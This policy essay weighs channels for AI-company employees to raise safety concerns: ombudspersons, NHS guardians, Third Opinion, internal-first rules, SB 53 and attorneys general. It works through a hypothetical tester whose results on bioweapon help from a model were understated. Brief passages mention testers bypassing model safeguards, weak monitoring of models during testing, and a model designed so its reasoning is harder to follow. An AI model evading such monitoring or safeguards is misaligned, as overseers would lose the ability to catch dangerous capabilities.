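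Because the role is informal, an ombudsperson does not accept notice on the organisation's behalf. In law, broadly, a company has notice of a problem once someone whose job includes receiving such information learns of it. The company may then have a duty to act and can no longer plead ignorance. A talk with an ombudsperson is meant to leave the company's legal position unchanged. The Ombuds Blog (2026) reports that the final draft of the revised standards, which went to members for comment in June, makes this even clearer. The draft also bars organisations from claiming to follow the standards while leaving out the parts they dislike.

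This protects people who want to think aloud, but it could leave the tester without legal protection. SB 53 and the federal bill protect internal reports to people with authority over the reporter or the problem. The bill's wording, which Gitau and colleagues quote, is authority to "investigate, discover, or terminate the misconduct". An ombudsperson who follows the standards cannot formally investigate misconduct or order anyone to stop it. A lawyer might argue that they can still "discover" misconduct, since the standards let them identify irregularities, but the tester would be unwise to rely on this untested argument.

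Reporting to an ombudsperson can also make retaliation harder to prove. An employee who claims retaliation usually has to show that the employer knew about the report, but the ombudsperson will have kept no lasting record of the conversation and will resist testifying about it. The conversation also would not trigger the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, so a large developer would struggle to satisfy that law with an ombudsperson alone.

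Even an ombudsperson's promise of confidentiality may not hold up in court. The American Bar Association's *Resolution 503* (2026) urges every state to adopt a model law on organisational ombudspersons, partly because their right to refuse to testify is uncertain. An ombudsperson who receives a subpoena today has to persuade a court to recognise a privilege on the facts of the case, and some states have no equivalent of the federal rule that allows courts to do so. The model law would prevent anyone from compelling disclosure, with a few exceptions. It would also prevent organisations from requiring people to visit the ombudsperson before making a formal complaint.

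One of the exceptions is an imminent risk of serious harm. The model law leaves the ombudsperson to judge whether this covers the release in ten days of an AI model that can help with a biological weapon. A tester who wants to keep control of the information should ask about this exception before describing the results.

Within these limits, an ombudsperson could still help the tester in an afternoon. With the tester's permission, they could ask the board's safety committee whether it had seen the raw results, without naming the tester. If the committee hadn't seen them and nobody acted to correct that, the tester could file a written report through the formal channel the same day.

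### England's Freedom to Speak Up Guardians

The best evidence on speak-up guardians comes from the National Health Service in England. In 2015 Sir Robert Francis, who had led the inquiry into poor care at Stafford Hospital, published a review, *Freedom to Speak Up*. It led to a network of local guardians and a National Guardian's Office to support them (Patient Safety Learning, 2026). Each organisation appoints and normally pays for its own guardian, although some buy the service from a commercial provider. The national office trained the guardians, advised them on difficult cases and published figures on their work.

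The last of those figures come from the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026 but has case data only for the first half of that year.

| Year | Cases raised with guardians |
|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 7,087 |
| 2018/19 | 12,244 |
| 2019/20 | 16,199 |
| 2020/21 | 20,388 |
| 2021/22 | 20,362 |
| 2022/23 | 25,209 |
| 2023/24 | 32,167 |
| 2024/25 | 38,158 |
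| April to September 2025 | 18,113 |

Annual cases brought to guardians rose more than fivefold in seven years. The number of guardians grew even faster, from about 200 in 2017 to 1,519 in March 2026, so cases per guardian have probably fallen. Cases may have risen as much because guardians became easier to reach as because employees trusted them more.

People seem willing to give a guardian their name, as only 12.2% of cases in the latest half-year were anonymous. That suggests many people will report without anonymity software if they can speak to a known person with a duty of confidence, though staff who distrust their guardian altogether presumably never appear in the figures. One ambulance service worker had told colleagues only fragments about a sexual assault, but disclosed it in full to a guardian because they trusted the guardian's independence. The case exposed gaps in the employer's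 procedures and contributed to national work on sexual safety. The worker later chose to leave.

In 2.6% of cases, or 475 in six months, people said they had suffered some detriment for speaking up. This count could easily leave out retaliation that came after the guardian recorded the case. Of the 5,304 people who gave feedback, 74.1% said they would speak up again. However, the number of respondents was less than a third of the number of cases, and people who had a bad experience may have been less inclined to fill in the form.

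Fewer NHS staff are confident that their organisation will act on concerns than feel safe raising them. In the 2025 NHS Staff Survey, 71.1% felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55.5% were confident that their organisation would address them. For concerns of any kind, the figures were 61.5% and 47.6%. The National Guardian's Office calls this difference an "action gap" and says it is widening. The survey's overall score for speaking up fell to its lowest in five years.

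The figures show that an organisation can have a guardian, a training programme and a rising number of cases while about half its workforce doubts that speaking up will change anything. It would be unfair to blame the guardians for this, since the survey covers all staff, most of whom have never consulted one, and the health service was under heavy strain.

Only 17% of the guardians' cases involved patient safety or the quality of care, while 41.6% involved inappropriate attitudes and behaviour (a case can fall under several headings). A guardian at an AI company would probably also spend much of the week on complaints about bad managers. The company would need a way to prioritise urgent reports about a model, and the guardian would need to be able to call someone who understood them.

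Guardians depend on the leaders they may have to challenge. The National Guardian's Office took 184 support calls from guardians in 2025/26, and over a third were from guardians who wanted help with the role itself, often because their leaders gave them too little backing or protected time. Nine in ten guardians would recommend the role, according to the office's *Nine out of ten guardians would recommend role to others* (2025), but they asked for more support in doing it.

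They now have less of it from outside. In July 2025 a government-commissioned review of patient safety by Penny Dash recommended handing the national office's responsibilities to healthcare providers and NHS England, the body that runs the service. The office closed on 30 June 2026. Guardians themselves survive, because the standard NHS contract for 2026/27 still requires them. NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* sets out who does what from July:

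- NHS England advises guardians, hosts their initial training and collects national data, for now only from NHS trusts and regional commissioning boards.
- Employers make sure that their guardians complete the training, publish the guardians' contact details and submit the case figures, which guardians used to send in themselves.
- The Care Quality Commission, the health and care regulator, checks trusts' arrangements during inspections.
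- The national register of guardians and the office's reviews of particular problems come to an end.

The Health Service Journal (2026) reported that experts had warned the takeover would have a "chilling effect" on staff. NHS England's own consultation raised a related concern, that guardians might hesitate to seek advice from a body that is also a regulator. NHS England has promised to keep its advisers suitably separate from the staff who handle whistleblowing reports about NHS organisations. It is too early to tell whether this works, and the narrower data collection will make comparison with earlier years difficult.

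An AI company that appointed a guardian now would start from a weaker position than an English hospital did in 2017, because no outside office would train the guardian or help them if the chief executive stopped replying.

### A bank director who answers for the system

British financial regulators put the responsibility on the board instead. Since 2016 larger banks and insurers have had to appoint a whistleblowers' champion, normally a non-executive director. The champion oversees the integrity, independence and effectiveness of the firm's whistleblowing arrangements, including the protection of people who use them, and makes sure the board gets a report on them at least once a year. Unlike a guardian, who supports the person with the concern, the champion doesn't have to deal with individual employees but must answer to the regulator if the system fails.

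An early test of the arrangement came in June 2016, a few months after the deadline for appointing champions, when Barclays received anonymous letters criticising a senior recruit. Its chief executive, Jes Staley, asked the bank's security staff to find out who had written one of them, but they failed. The board learned of this early in 2017, after an employee raised it. In 2018 the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Staley £642,430 and required Barclays to report to them every year on how it handled whistleblowing.

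Having a champion did not stop a chief executive from hunting for the author of an anonymous letter, which is what a tester would fear if only four colleagues knew the same information. Most of the new rules took effect only that September, so the system was not yet complete. But an employee was willing to report the hunt, the board took it up, and regulators could fine the chief executive personally. SB 53 already sends internal reports to directors, but it makes no particular director responsible for the channel, though a company could easily name one.

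### Advice from outside the company

Ombudspersons, guardians and champions all belong to the organisation in some way. Two ideas from the AI field would let employees get advice outside it.

Kevin Frazier, an American law professor, proposed an AI safety hotline in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2024, three months after the "Right to Warn" letter. It would give advice rather than take reports. Frazier thought a right to warn would do little for employees who had only a suspicion and did not know whether it justified the risk of a formal report. They could call for a quick, confidential conversation with someone who knew the field before deciding whether to report. Volunteers with AI expertise could staff the hotline at first.

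A phone line suits a ten-day timetable, but the person who answers may know nothing about biological testing. Callers will also struggle to get useful advice on a suspicion without describing what prompted it, and a nervous caller could disclose confidential material within a minute. The hotline seems to have remained a proposal.

Third Opinion is a working service with much the same purpose. AIWI launched it in December 2024, when the group was still called OAISIS, and developed it with one of the OpenAI whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Third Opinion* page explains how it runs:

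1. The employee writes a question that contains no confidential information and nothing that points to them or their company. They submit it through a form that works only over Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from.
2. The site issues a login code. It stores no contact details and so cannot send notifications, which means the employee has to keep checking for a reply.
3. AIWI staff help to sharpen the question, if necessary in an anonymous call, and agree with the employee on which independent experts to approach.
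4. The experts see the question only after accepting confidentiality terms. AIWI relays their answers and any follow-up questions.
5. The employee decides what to do next. AIWI deletes the exchange after 21 days of inactivity.

In AIWI's worked example, an employee called Tom wants to know whether his company should publish its model evaluations. AIWI's staff reword his question to ask which factors should decide whether any developer publishes its evaluations, and what precedents exist. They identify three researchers as possible experts, and the answers arrive over three weeks.

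Three weeks is too long for the tester. AIWI says it can try to speed things up, but it does not promise that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right. The ban on confidential details is a bigger constraint. The tester could ask how much help with a biological weapon, in a test with the safeguards bypassed, should delay a release. But they most need to know whether "minor" is a fair word for the results, and they could not show anyone the results to find out.

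The service partly addresses this problem. If the employee is still worried, AIWI can put them in touch with whistleblower lawyers, with whom they can speak freely under legal privilege. Where the law allows, AIWI will then introduce the same experts to the lawyers. An expert might then be able to judge the tester's actual evidence, though arranging this in ten days would take some luck.

AIWI does not appear to have published how many people have used Third Opinion or how any real case turned out, so outsiders can judge the service's design but not its results. Its founder, Karl Koch, said in a 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, that the group had supplied specially secured devices to some people at risk, so it has evidently dealt with real insiders. Koch estimated that a few thousand people worldwide are close enough to the most serious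 risks, and that perhaps dozens of them might one day have to decide whether to blow the whistle. With a population that small, a low number of users would not prove that the service had failed.

### Is advice worth having from someone with no power?

The demand looks real. In the same interview, Koch gave some figures from AIWI's anonymous survey, though still no sample size. About half of the respondents had little confidence that they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious risk, and more than 90% could not name any organisation that supports whistleblowers. One respondent feared turning a minor issue into a crisis.

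The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, had been in that position. As an outside tester of GPT-4 in 2022, he came to think that OpenAI's testing project was too small and its early safeguards ineffective. He consulted friends in AI safety, then took the matter to the company's board, and OpenAI dropped him from the programme. Labenz says he would have liked a service like AIWI's at the time. He now donates to the group and volunteers for it, so he isn't a neutral witness, but his account suggests that people turn to friends for advice when no adviser exists.

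Early advice can also affect the legal outcome. Koch described a Google employee who reported research misconduct internally, lost the job and later reached a settlement. The employee happened to have used the word "fraud" in some emails, which helped whistleblower law apply, and happened to have a friend who knew a suitable lawyer. A competent adviser could have suggested the word and recommended a lawyer. *Launching Third Opinion*, the post that announced the service, argues that companies benefit too, because people who cannot get a private opinion may leak a concern just to find out whether it is a real issue.

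However, none of these advisers can delay a release. People talk to them partly because someone with no authority over launches or careers is easier to approach with a half-formed worry. But seeking advice takes time, and if a tester spends three weeks establishing that the concern was justified, the model will already be public. With a deadline this close, it would be safer to prepare the formal report while seeking advice, and to set a date for filing it whether or not the advice has come.

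Dependence on the employer is harder to overcome. The ombuds standards try to limit it with a protected budget and direct access to the organization's leaders, and the American Bar Association's model law adds access to separate lawyers. But a company can still close the office. Guardians in England had the support of a national body until the government abolished it. AI developers could reduce the problem by jointly funding an outside office, so that no single company could dismiss an inconvenient adviser. Third Opinion is already independent of the companies, but it has no access to their documents or boards.

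AI companies' critics should worry most that an adviser may listen to complaints without getting anything fixed. An employee who feels heard may let the matter drop, and an employer that has not received notice has less reason to act. The American Bar Association's supporting report presents the lack of notice as an advantage, since under the model law organisations could be confident of not being liable for communications with the ombudsperson. The headline NHS figures cannot show whether guardians have had the effect critics fear, because they cover how many people came and whether they would come again, but not how often the employer fixed the problem. A company that copied the scheme should record how often problems are fixed from the start.

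An AI company could also design the role so that concerns are less likely to get lost. If the speak-up guardian were a covered employee with written authority to investigate, telling the guardian would probably count as a protected disclosure under SB 53. The guardian could also have the right to bring a safety concern to a board committee within, say, two days. But the tester could no longer talk to the guardian off the record, because the company would know whatever the guardian knew. The private conversation is therefore better held outside the company, ideally with a lawyer who represents the employee.

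## Must an employee tell the company first?

Once the tester has taken advice and decided to make a formal report, they could send it to the company, to an authority, or to both on the same day. Some laws leave that choice to the employee. Others have an internal-first rule, which protects an external report only if the employee told the company beforehand. Under such a rule, a tester who went straight to an authority could have no protection against dismissal, even if they were right about the model.

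An internal-first rule affects only employees who would otherwise go straight to an authority, and many of them will have a specific reason to distrust their employer. Much of the debate is about how good those reasons usually are and who should judge them.

### Compulsion, free choice and incentives

In New York, Section 740 of the Labor Law protects a report to a public body only if the employee has first made a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor. An employee can skip this step if they reasonably believe that the supervisor would destroy evidence, or already knows about the problem and won't correct it. They can also skip it if there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety. As the statute is worded, though, that danger has to exist, so a tester who honestly believes in it but has misread the results may not be protected if they skip this step.

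The EU also nearly required employees to report internally first. Under the European Commission's April 2018 proposal for the Whistleblower Directive, most employees who went to an authority would have qualified for protection only if they had already reported internally and the company had failed to act within a reasonable time, at most three months. They could have gone straight to an authority if the company had no channel, if they could not reasonably be expected to use it for that kind of report, or if they had reasonable grounds to think an internal report would jeopardise an official investigation.

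The European Parliament pressed for free choice, and the Directive adopted in 2019 mostly provides it. Article 7 requires member states to encourage internal reports where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation. Article 10 lets people report to an authority directly or after an internal report. Koivula and Koch explain that they can also report to an authority while the internal process is still under way. An employee who skips the company doesn't have to give a reason, whereas under the 2018 text they might have had to persuade a court that an exception applied. France had required employees to start with their employer since 2016, and dropped the requirement in 2022 to comply.

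Both SB 53 and the U.S. Senate bill let employees decide whether to tell the company first. LawAI counts this as one of SB 53's advantages. SB 53 also forbids developers to adopt policies or contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, so a company could hardly require them to report internally first. The Senate bill lists government recipients and people inside the company as alternatives, and it bars employers from using a contract to take these rights away.

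The SEC's whistleblower programme doesn't require employees to tell the company first, but it gives them a reason to. It pays tipsters between 10% and 30% of the money collected when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. Only new information qualifies, so an employee who reports internally first risks losing the award to a colleague who goes straight to the SEC. To remove that risk, the SEC treats an employee's information as if it had arrived on the date of the internal report, provided the employee also reports to the SEC within 120 days. For example, an engineer who tells the company about a fraud on 1 March and the SEC on 20 June is treated as having reported before a colleague who told the SEC on 1 April. Taking part in the company's internal process can also increase the award.

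When the SEC was writing these rules in 2010 and 2011, business groups asked it to make an internal report a condition of any award, and it refused. But it adopted something close to an internal-first rule for directors, compliance officers and auditors. They can usually earn an award only if they tell senior people at the company and then wait 120 days, unless an earlier report is needed to prevent substantial harm to investors or the company is obstructing an investigation.

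The reasoning is that such people are already paid to find problems and report them internally. SB 53 instead lets the equivalent staff, its covered employees, go straight to the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk.

The SEC's incentive would be hard to copy in AI law as it stands. It works by preserving an employee's priority for an award, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers awards.

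### A vice president who told only his company

Encouraging employees to report internally first can hurt them if another part of the law protects only those who report externally. Paul Somers, a vice president at the data-centre owner Digital Realty Trust, told senior managers, but not the SEC, that he suspected violations of securities law. The company dismissed him soon afterwards.

Somers sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, which forbids retaliation against a "whistleblower". The Act defines a whistleblower as a person who gives the SEC information about a securities violation. The SEC's rules had also protected employees who had reported only internally, but in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Act's definition excluded them. Somers therefore had no claim under the Act.

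An older law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, does protect internal reports at listed companies, but the employee has to complain to the Labor Department within 180 days, and Somers had not done so. Dodd-Frank lets people go directly to court, gives them years to do it, and doubles their back pay.

The ruling also leaves a gap in protection during the 120-day window. An engineer who tells the company in March and the SEC in June keeps the March reporting date for an award. But if the company fires them in April, Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation doesn't cover them, because they haven't yet told the SEC. An engineer at a privately held AI developer could be worse off, since Sarbanes-Oxley mostly applies to listed companies. They would have to rely on state law, such as California's § 1102.5.

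The federal AI bill avoids this problem. It defines the "covered individual" it protects by the person's work for the company, not by whom they have told, and a separate paragraph protects internal reports. SB 53 also protects internal reports whether or not the employee contacts an authority. Under either text, a tester could report internally first without losing protection, provided the report went to one of the listed people.

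### The case for telling the company first

The most obvious reason to report internally first is speed. An executive could postpone a release the same day, and it isn't clear that any American authority could. But employees can already report internally if they choose to. Requiring it would add only reports from people who expect internal reporting to fail, and an executive could refuse to act on those just as quickly.

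Colleagues also know how the team ran the trials, which results it could repeat and how much the model's advice would have helped somebody build a weapon. But whoever wrote "minor" had the same context. An authority can also ask the company to explain the results, though the company will then know that somebody is looking into them.

The argument from secrecy is especially strong in AI, because a full account of the tester's results might describe how the team bypassed the safeguards and what the model then said. Those details would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and a general government hotline is not built to hold them securely. This is a good reason to leave them out of a first report, and for authorities to set up secure channels. It is a weaker reason to make the tester wait, because they can tell an official that the results were understated without attaching them.

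Employers also worry about mistaken alarms. A colleague might clear up in ten minutes a misunderstanding that would occupy an agency for weeks, and an agency with two or three AI specialists can't handle many such cases. The problem grows with the number of reports. If Koch's estimate is roughly right and only dozens of people close to the most serious risks will ever face this decision, their reports would not overwhelm an agency. A law covering lesser harms at thousands of companies would bring in far more reports, making early triage more important.

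Business groups also told the SEC that an easy external route would undermine companies' own compliance systems. It could just as well strengthen them, because a company that wants to hear about its problems first would have to run a channel people trust. Under an internal-first rule, employees would have to use the company's channel before going outside, however badly it worked.

### What an internal report gives away

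An employee who reports internally shows the company what they know. If senior managers are responsible for the problem, they can then rewrite the summary, restrict access to the logs or agree on a story before an investigator arrives. A well-run channel would bypass them and copy the records first, but the employee can't know whether the company will do this until after reporting. An exception for cases where the employer would destroy evidence only partly helps, because the employee has to predict the misconduct and may later have to defend that prediction in court.

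Koivula and Koch suggest that employees keep a dated chronology of events and prepare to lose access to work systems suddenly once the employer learns of the report. A chronology written from memory is safer than a folder of copied files, which could give the company a separate reason to dismiss the employee.

Fear of retaliation is likely to be employees' strongest objection to telling the company first. An employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about, so a confidential report to an authority offers protection that an internal report can't. That protection may be weak if investigators ask questions based on information that only a few people had. According to AIWI, the National Whistleblower Center advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially where the company's legal department handles the reports.

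However, telling the company first can help an employee who is later dismissed, because a written internal report proves that the employer knew of the concern and when it learned of it. If the company has only heard a rumour that somebody called a regulator, it can more easily deny that the call had anything to do with the dismissal.

Delay would be easier to fix than the other problems. A law could let an employee go to an authority 48 hours after telling the company, instead of three months. But lawmakers would have to either choose one period for both a model launch and an accounting fraud that has run for years, or write a separate rule for urgent dangers. With a separate rule, the employee would again have to guess whether a court would agree that the danger was urgent.

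### Where people report first, and what happens to them

Most people who report wrongdoing tell their employer first, even when no law requires it. In 2011 the Ethics Resource Center, an American research group, surveyed several thousand employees about misconduct they had seen at work. About one in six of those who reported it told someone outside the company, and about 2% told only outsiders.

A large reward doesn't seem to change this much. In 2010 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published interviews with 26 people who had brought fraud cases against drug companies under a law that pays whistleblowers a share of the money recovered. Twenty-two had worked inside the companies, and 18 of those had first tried to fix the problem there. The SEC reports a similar share, about three-quarters, among its award recipients. Both samples include only people who eventually went outside, so they exclude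 those whose company solved the problem. Even so, they suggest that an internal-first rule would change the behaviour of a fairly small group.

Internal reports often achieve little. In 2013 the British charity Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich studied 1,000 people who had called the charity's advice line. Most had raised their concern only once or twice, usually inside the organisation. Three-quarters said nobody had done anything about the wrongdoing, and 60% had received no response from management. People tend to call an advice line when something has gone badly, so the rates among all workers who raise concerns are probably lower.

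Evidence on retaliation is harder to interpret. AIWI cites research by Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, and colleagues, which found that the employee had reported internally in more than nine out of ten retaliation cases against companies under federal whistleblower laws. AIWI uses this to warn that reporting internally may increase the risk to the employee. But the figure is a share of cases, so it depends heavily on how many people report internally in the first place.

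Imagine 1,000 people who report wrongdoing, 100 of whom suffer retaliation. In line with Kohn's finding, 90 of the 100 had reported inside.

| | Reported inside | Went straight outside |
|---|---|---|
| **If 950 people report inside and 50 outside** | | |
| Retaliation cases | 90 | 10 |
| Risk per person | 9.5% | 20% |
| **If 500 people report inside and 500 outside** | | |
| Retaliation cases | 90 | 10 |
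| Risk per person | 18% | 2% |

In the first scenario, people who go straight outside are about twice as likely to suffer retaliation as people who report inside. In the second, people who report inside are nine times as likely to suffer it. The surveys suggest the real world looks more like the first, so Kohn's finding doesn't establish that internal reports are riskier. It also doesn't establish that they are safer, because court cases leave out everyone who never sued, and people who go outside may have more serious concerns or already be on bad terms with their employer.

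The best-known evidence in favour of internal reporting comes from Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's study of nearly two million internal reports, discussed earlier. The data came from NAVEX, which runs Anthropic's hotline. Stubben and Welch wrote in a 2018 summary that a one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's use of its internal system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years.

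This is encouraging for companies that want more internal reports, but it offers little evidence about the order of reporting. Stubben and Welch compared firms with many internal reports to firms with few, not employees who reported internally first to employees who went straight to a regulator. Firms that fix problems early should face fewer lawsuits and fines, but so should firms whose employees complain internally and never tell the government, even if nobody fixes the problem.

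Too few cases at AI companies are known for statistics, but one recent case shows how an internal warning can fail even when it reaches the right people. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from twenty House Democrats based on New York Times reporting. According to the letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

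If that account is right, the employees did what supporters of internal-first rules would want. They had relevant knowledge and gave an early warning to people with the power to act, but commercial pressure outweighed their warning. An authority that heard the same warning might have asked OpenAI about its monitoring while there was still time, though it might equally have done nothing.

### The OpenAI dismissals of 2026

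On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had parted ways with three people who had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). The three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the breach independently (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

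The inquiry reportedly began with a leak. On 1 September, *The Information* published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design was said to make its reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI's security team then called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. This account comes from the Wall Street Journal, as summarised in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). OpenAI reportedly suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company, partly through disappearing messages.

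OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with several clear violations of its information policies. It did not disclose what the violations were and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

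The researchers replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, written by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking the Astra story and say they do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. In the letter and in posts on social media, each described a different dispute:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, he said.
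- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, but was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.
- Wang said OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting, and the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

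Outsiders can't settle this dispute from what either side has published. A company that finds its designs in the press has good reason to look for the source, and nobody can check what someone shared in messages that have disappeared. But OpenAI has given the public nothing specific to verify, and the researchers say the company never raised with them some of the allegations now circulating.

Critics have been less cautious. In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly firing people for doing so. Koch runs AIWI and has an obvious interest in the argument. The House Democrats also wrote of "apparent whistleblowers". Their letter of 29 October asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising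 safety concerns. They asked for answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

An earlier dispute at OpenAI is more relevant to how far up the company an employee may take a concern. OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said the alleged leak was a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers. In a podcast interview that June, he also said the company had earlier given him a formal warning for sending board members a memo about weak security. OpenAI said the concerns he raised internally, including with the board, did not lead to his departure.

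None of this cleanly tests internal-first rules, because Korbak and colleagues describe open disagreement inside the company and collaboration with outside experts, not a formal complaint to a hotline or a government office. METR and Greenblatt are not recipients under SB 53, so the Act would not clearly have protected a warning to them about a catastrophic risk. It could have protected the same warning made to the California Attorney General. An employee may therefore have more legal protection when warning officials who have never seen the model than when warning the evaluator the company hired to study it.

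The case also shows a limit of the usual advice to use encrypted tools such as Signal, which Koivula and Koch recommend for talking to lawyers and support organisations. Encryption protects messages in transit, but it doesn't help much if the employer asks the sender to unlock the phone. The tester should ask a lawyer in advance how to respond to such a request.

### Ten days on the clock

The designs look very different when the release is ten days away.

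| Rule | Can the tester go straight to an authority? | Effect on the ten days |
|---|---|---|
| New York, section 740 | Only after trying to tell a supervisor, unless an exception applies | The tester must alert the company or rely on an exception |
| Commission's 2018 proposal | Only under an exception | The company could have until about 80 days after the release |
| EU Directive | Yes, for a suspected breach of covered law | Both reports can go in on day one |
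| SB 53 | Yes, to the Attorney General or a federal authority | Both reports can go in on day one |
| SEC programme | Yes, for a suspected securities violation | The 120-day window closes about 110 days after the release |

A tester who is free to choose whom to tell first has more options, but waiting for the company leaves the authority less time to act before the launch. Ordinary response times offer little help, since company updates tend to come after about a month and an authority may take several months. To get an answer before the launch, the tester has to ask for something smaller than a full investigation.

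AIWI suggests that insiders first consider how likely it is that senior managers don't know about the problem. If the managers have read only the summary, an internal report gives them information they need. If they have seen the raw results and approved the release anyway, they mostly learn who objects. A tester who doesn't know which is true can find out fairly easily by asking whether the people approving the release have seen the raw results.

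On day one, the tester could write a short dated account with a lawyer's help and send it through the company's anonymous channel. The account should give the release date in the first line, then ask that one question and request that it reach the board's safety committee. At the same time, the lawyer could prepare a report to the Attorney General that leaves out the details of how the team bypassed the safeguards.

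If the company hasn't answered by the end of day two, the tester should send the external report. That leaves the authority eight days, which is a short time if it needs to find a biologist. Waiting until day nine to be fair to the company would leave the authority only one day. If the company replies that the board has seen the results and postponed the release, the tester may not need to report externally, or can do so with less urgency.

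Going to the authority first makes more sense than waiting even two days if the internal channel leads to the executive who approved the summary, or if the tester has reason to think that somebody will alter the test records. Otherwise, sending both reports on day one has little downside if the authority keeps the tester's name confidential. Reporting early gives the official the ten days before the release to act, and the official can close the file if the company fixes the problem.

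## What can an attorney general do with a report about AI risk?

An attorney general is a government's chief lawyer. Every American state has an attorney general who represents the state in court, advises its agencies and sues companies that break its laws. Voters elect most state attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Delaware. The president appoints the US Attorney General, who runs the Department of Justice, which enforces federal law.

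If the tester reports outside the company on day two, California's Attorney General is the obvious recipient. SB 53 says only "the Attorney General", and Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says it is unclear whether that means the state or federal one. The term more naturally means the state's, because the same section lets employees use the state hotline. The tester has little need to settle the question, because SB 53 also protects reports to any federal authority.

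The federal attorney general could probably do less with the report. There is no federal equivalent of SB 53 to enforce, so prosecutors would have to find that the company had committed fraud or some other ordinary offence.

### Subpoenas, lawsuits and settlements

State attorneys general can demand documents and compel testimony before they file a lawsuit, as the law firm Benesch explains, so the tester could describe the raw results and say where the company keeps them without copying anything. The Attorney General could then demand the test logs and every draft of the summary. The company might contest the demand in court for longer than ten days, but deleting the records would be much riskier after receiving the demand.

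If the documents show a violation, the Attorney General can sue for penalties or ask a judge to order the company to change its practices. Many cases end in a settlement, and the company often agrees to continuing duties such as regular reports to the Attorney General's office. For an AI developer, those duties may matter more than the payment because they can also cover its next model.

### A call to California's hotline

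California's hotline dates from 2004. Under *Labor Code section 1102.7*, it takes calls from anyone with information about possible violations of state or federal law, or about a company's breach of its duties to shareholders, investors or employees. A contractor can therefore call, but California's whistleblower law would not protect them if they lost the work as a result. SB 53 also lets covered employees use the hotline to report a catastrophic risk even if no law has been broken.

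The Attorney General has to refer each hotline call to the appropriate authority. That makes sense for a complaint about unpaid wages, which another agency handles. For a breach of SB 53, the appropriate authority is presumably the Attorney General's own litigators. If a caller reports a dangerous model but no law has been broken, it is hard to say which authority would be appropriate.

According to a lawyer's 2010 blog post, *Dropping a Dime in California*, callers heard a recorded message that encouraged them to notify an appropriate agency, directed complaints about retaliation to the Labor Commissioner, and offered to connect anyone who needed to know where to report with a member of staff. The message may well have changed since, but the California Department of Industrial Relations prints the same telephone number on its workplace notice.

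The statute gives callers only limited confidentiality. The Attorney General, or the agency that receives the referral, must keep the information and the names of the caller and employer confidential "during the initial review", but the statute doesn't define when that review ends. LawAI's view that California's external channels have no confidentiality requirement is therefore too strong for the initial review of a hotline call, but fair for what follows. The rule also refers only to calls, so it may not cover a written report like the one the tester's lawyer is preparing. The statute doesn't guarantee anonymity either. The lawyer could send the report without naming the tester, keep a dated copy to prove that the tester was behind it, and ask the office for a written assurance of confidentiality before saying more.

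The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts reports from covered employees from the state's public records law, so neither a journalist nor the company can use that law to obtain one. The Attorney General may share these reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. That list omits the reporter's identity, which looks like an oversight because the section on the Attorney General's annual report does protect it.

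That annual report begins on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53 took effect. It must give the Legislature and the Governor anonymised, aggregated information about the reports from covered employees that the Attorney General has reviewed. It need not include unreviewed reports or reports from other employees. The Attorney General must also leave out anything that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality, so if only two or three people have used the channel, the first edition may contain little more than the number of reports. Even that would be useful, since no AI company publishes this number for its internal channel.

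### A danger that breaks no law

SB 53 lets the tester report a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't give the Attorney General a matching power to deal with it. The Attorney General can sue a large developer in four situations:

- It fails to publish or submit a document that SB 53 requires.
- It makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about how it follows its own safety framework.
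- It fails to report a critical safety incident.
- It breaks its own safety framework.

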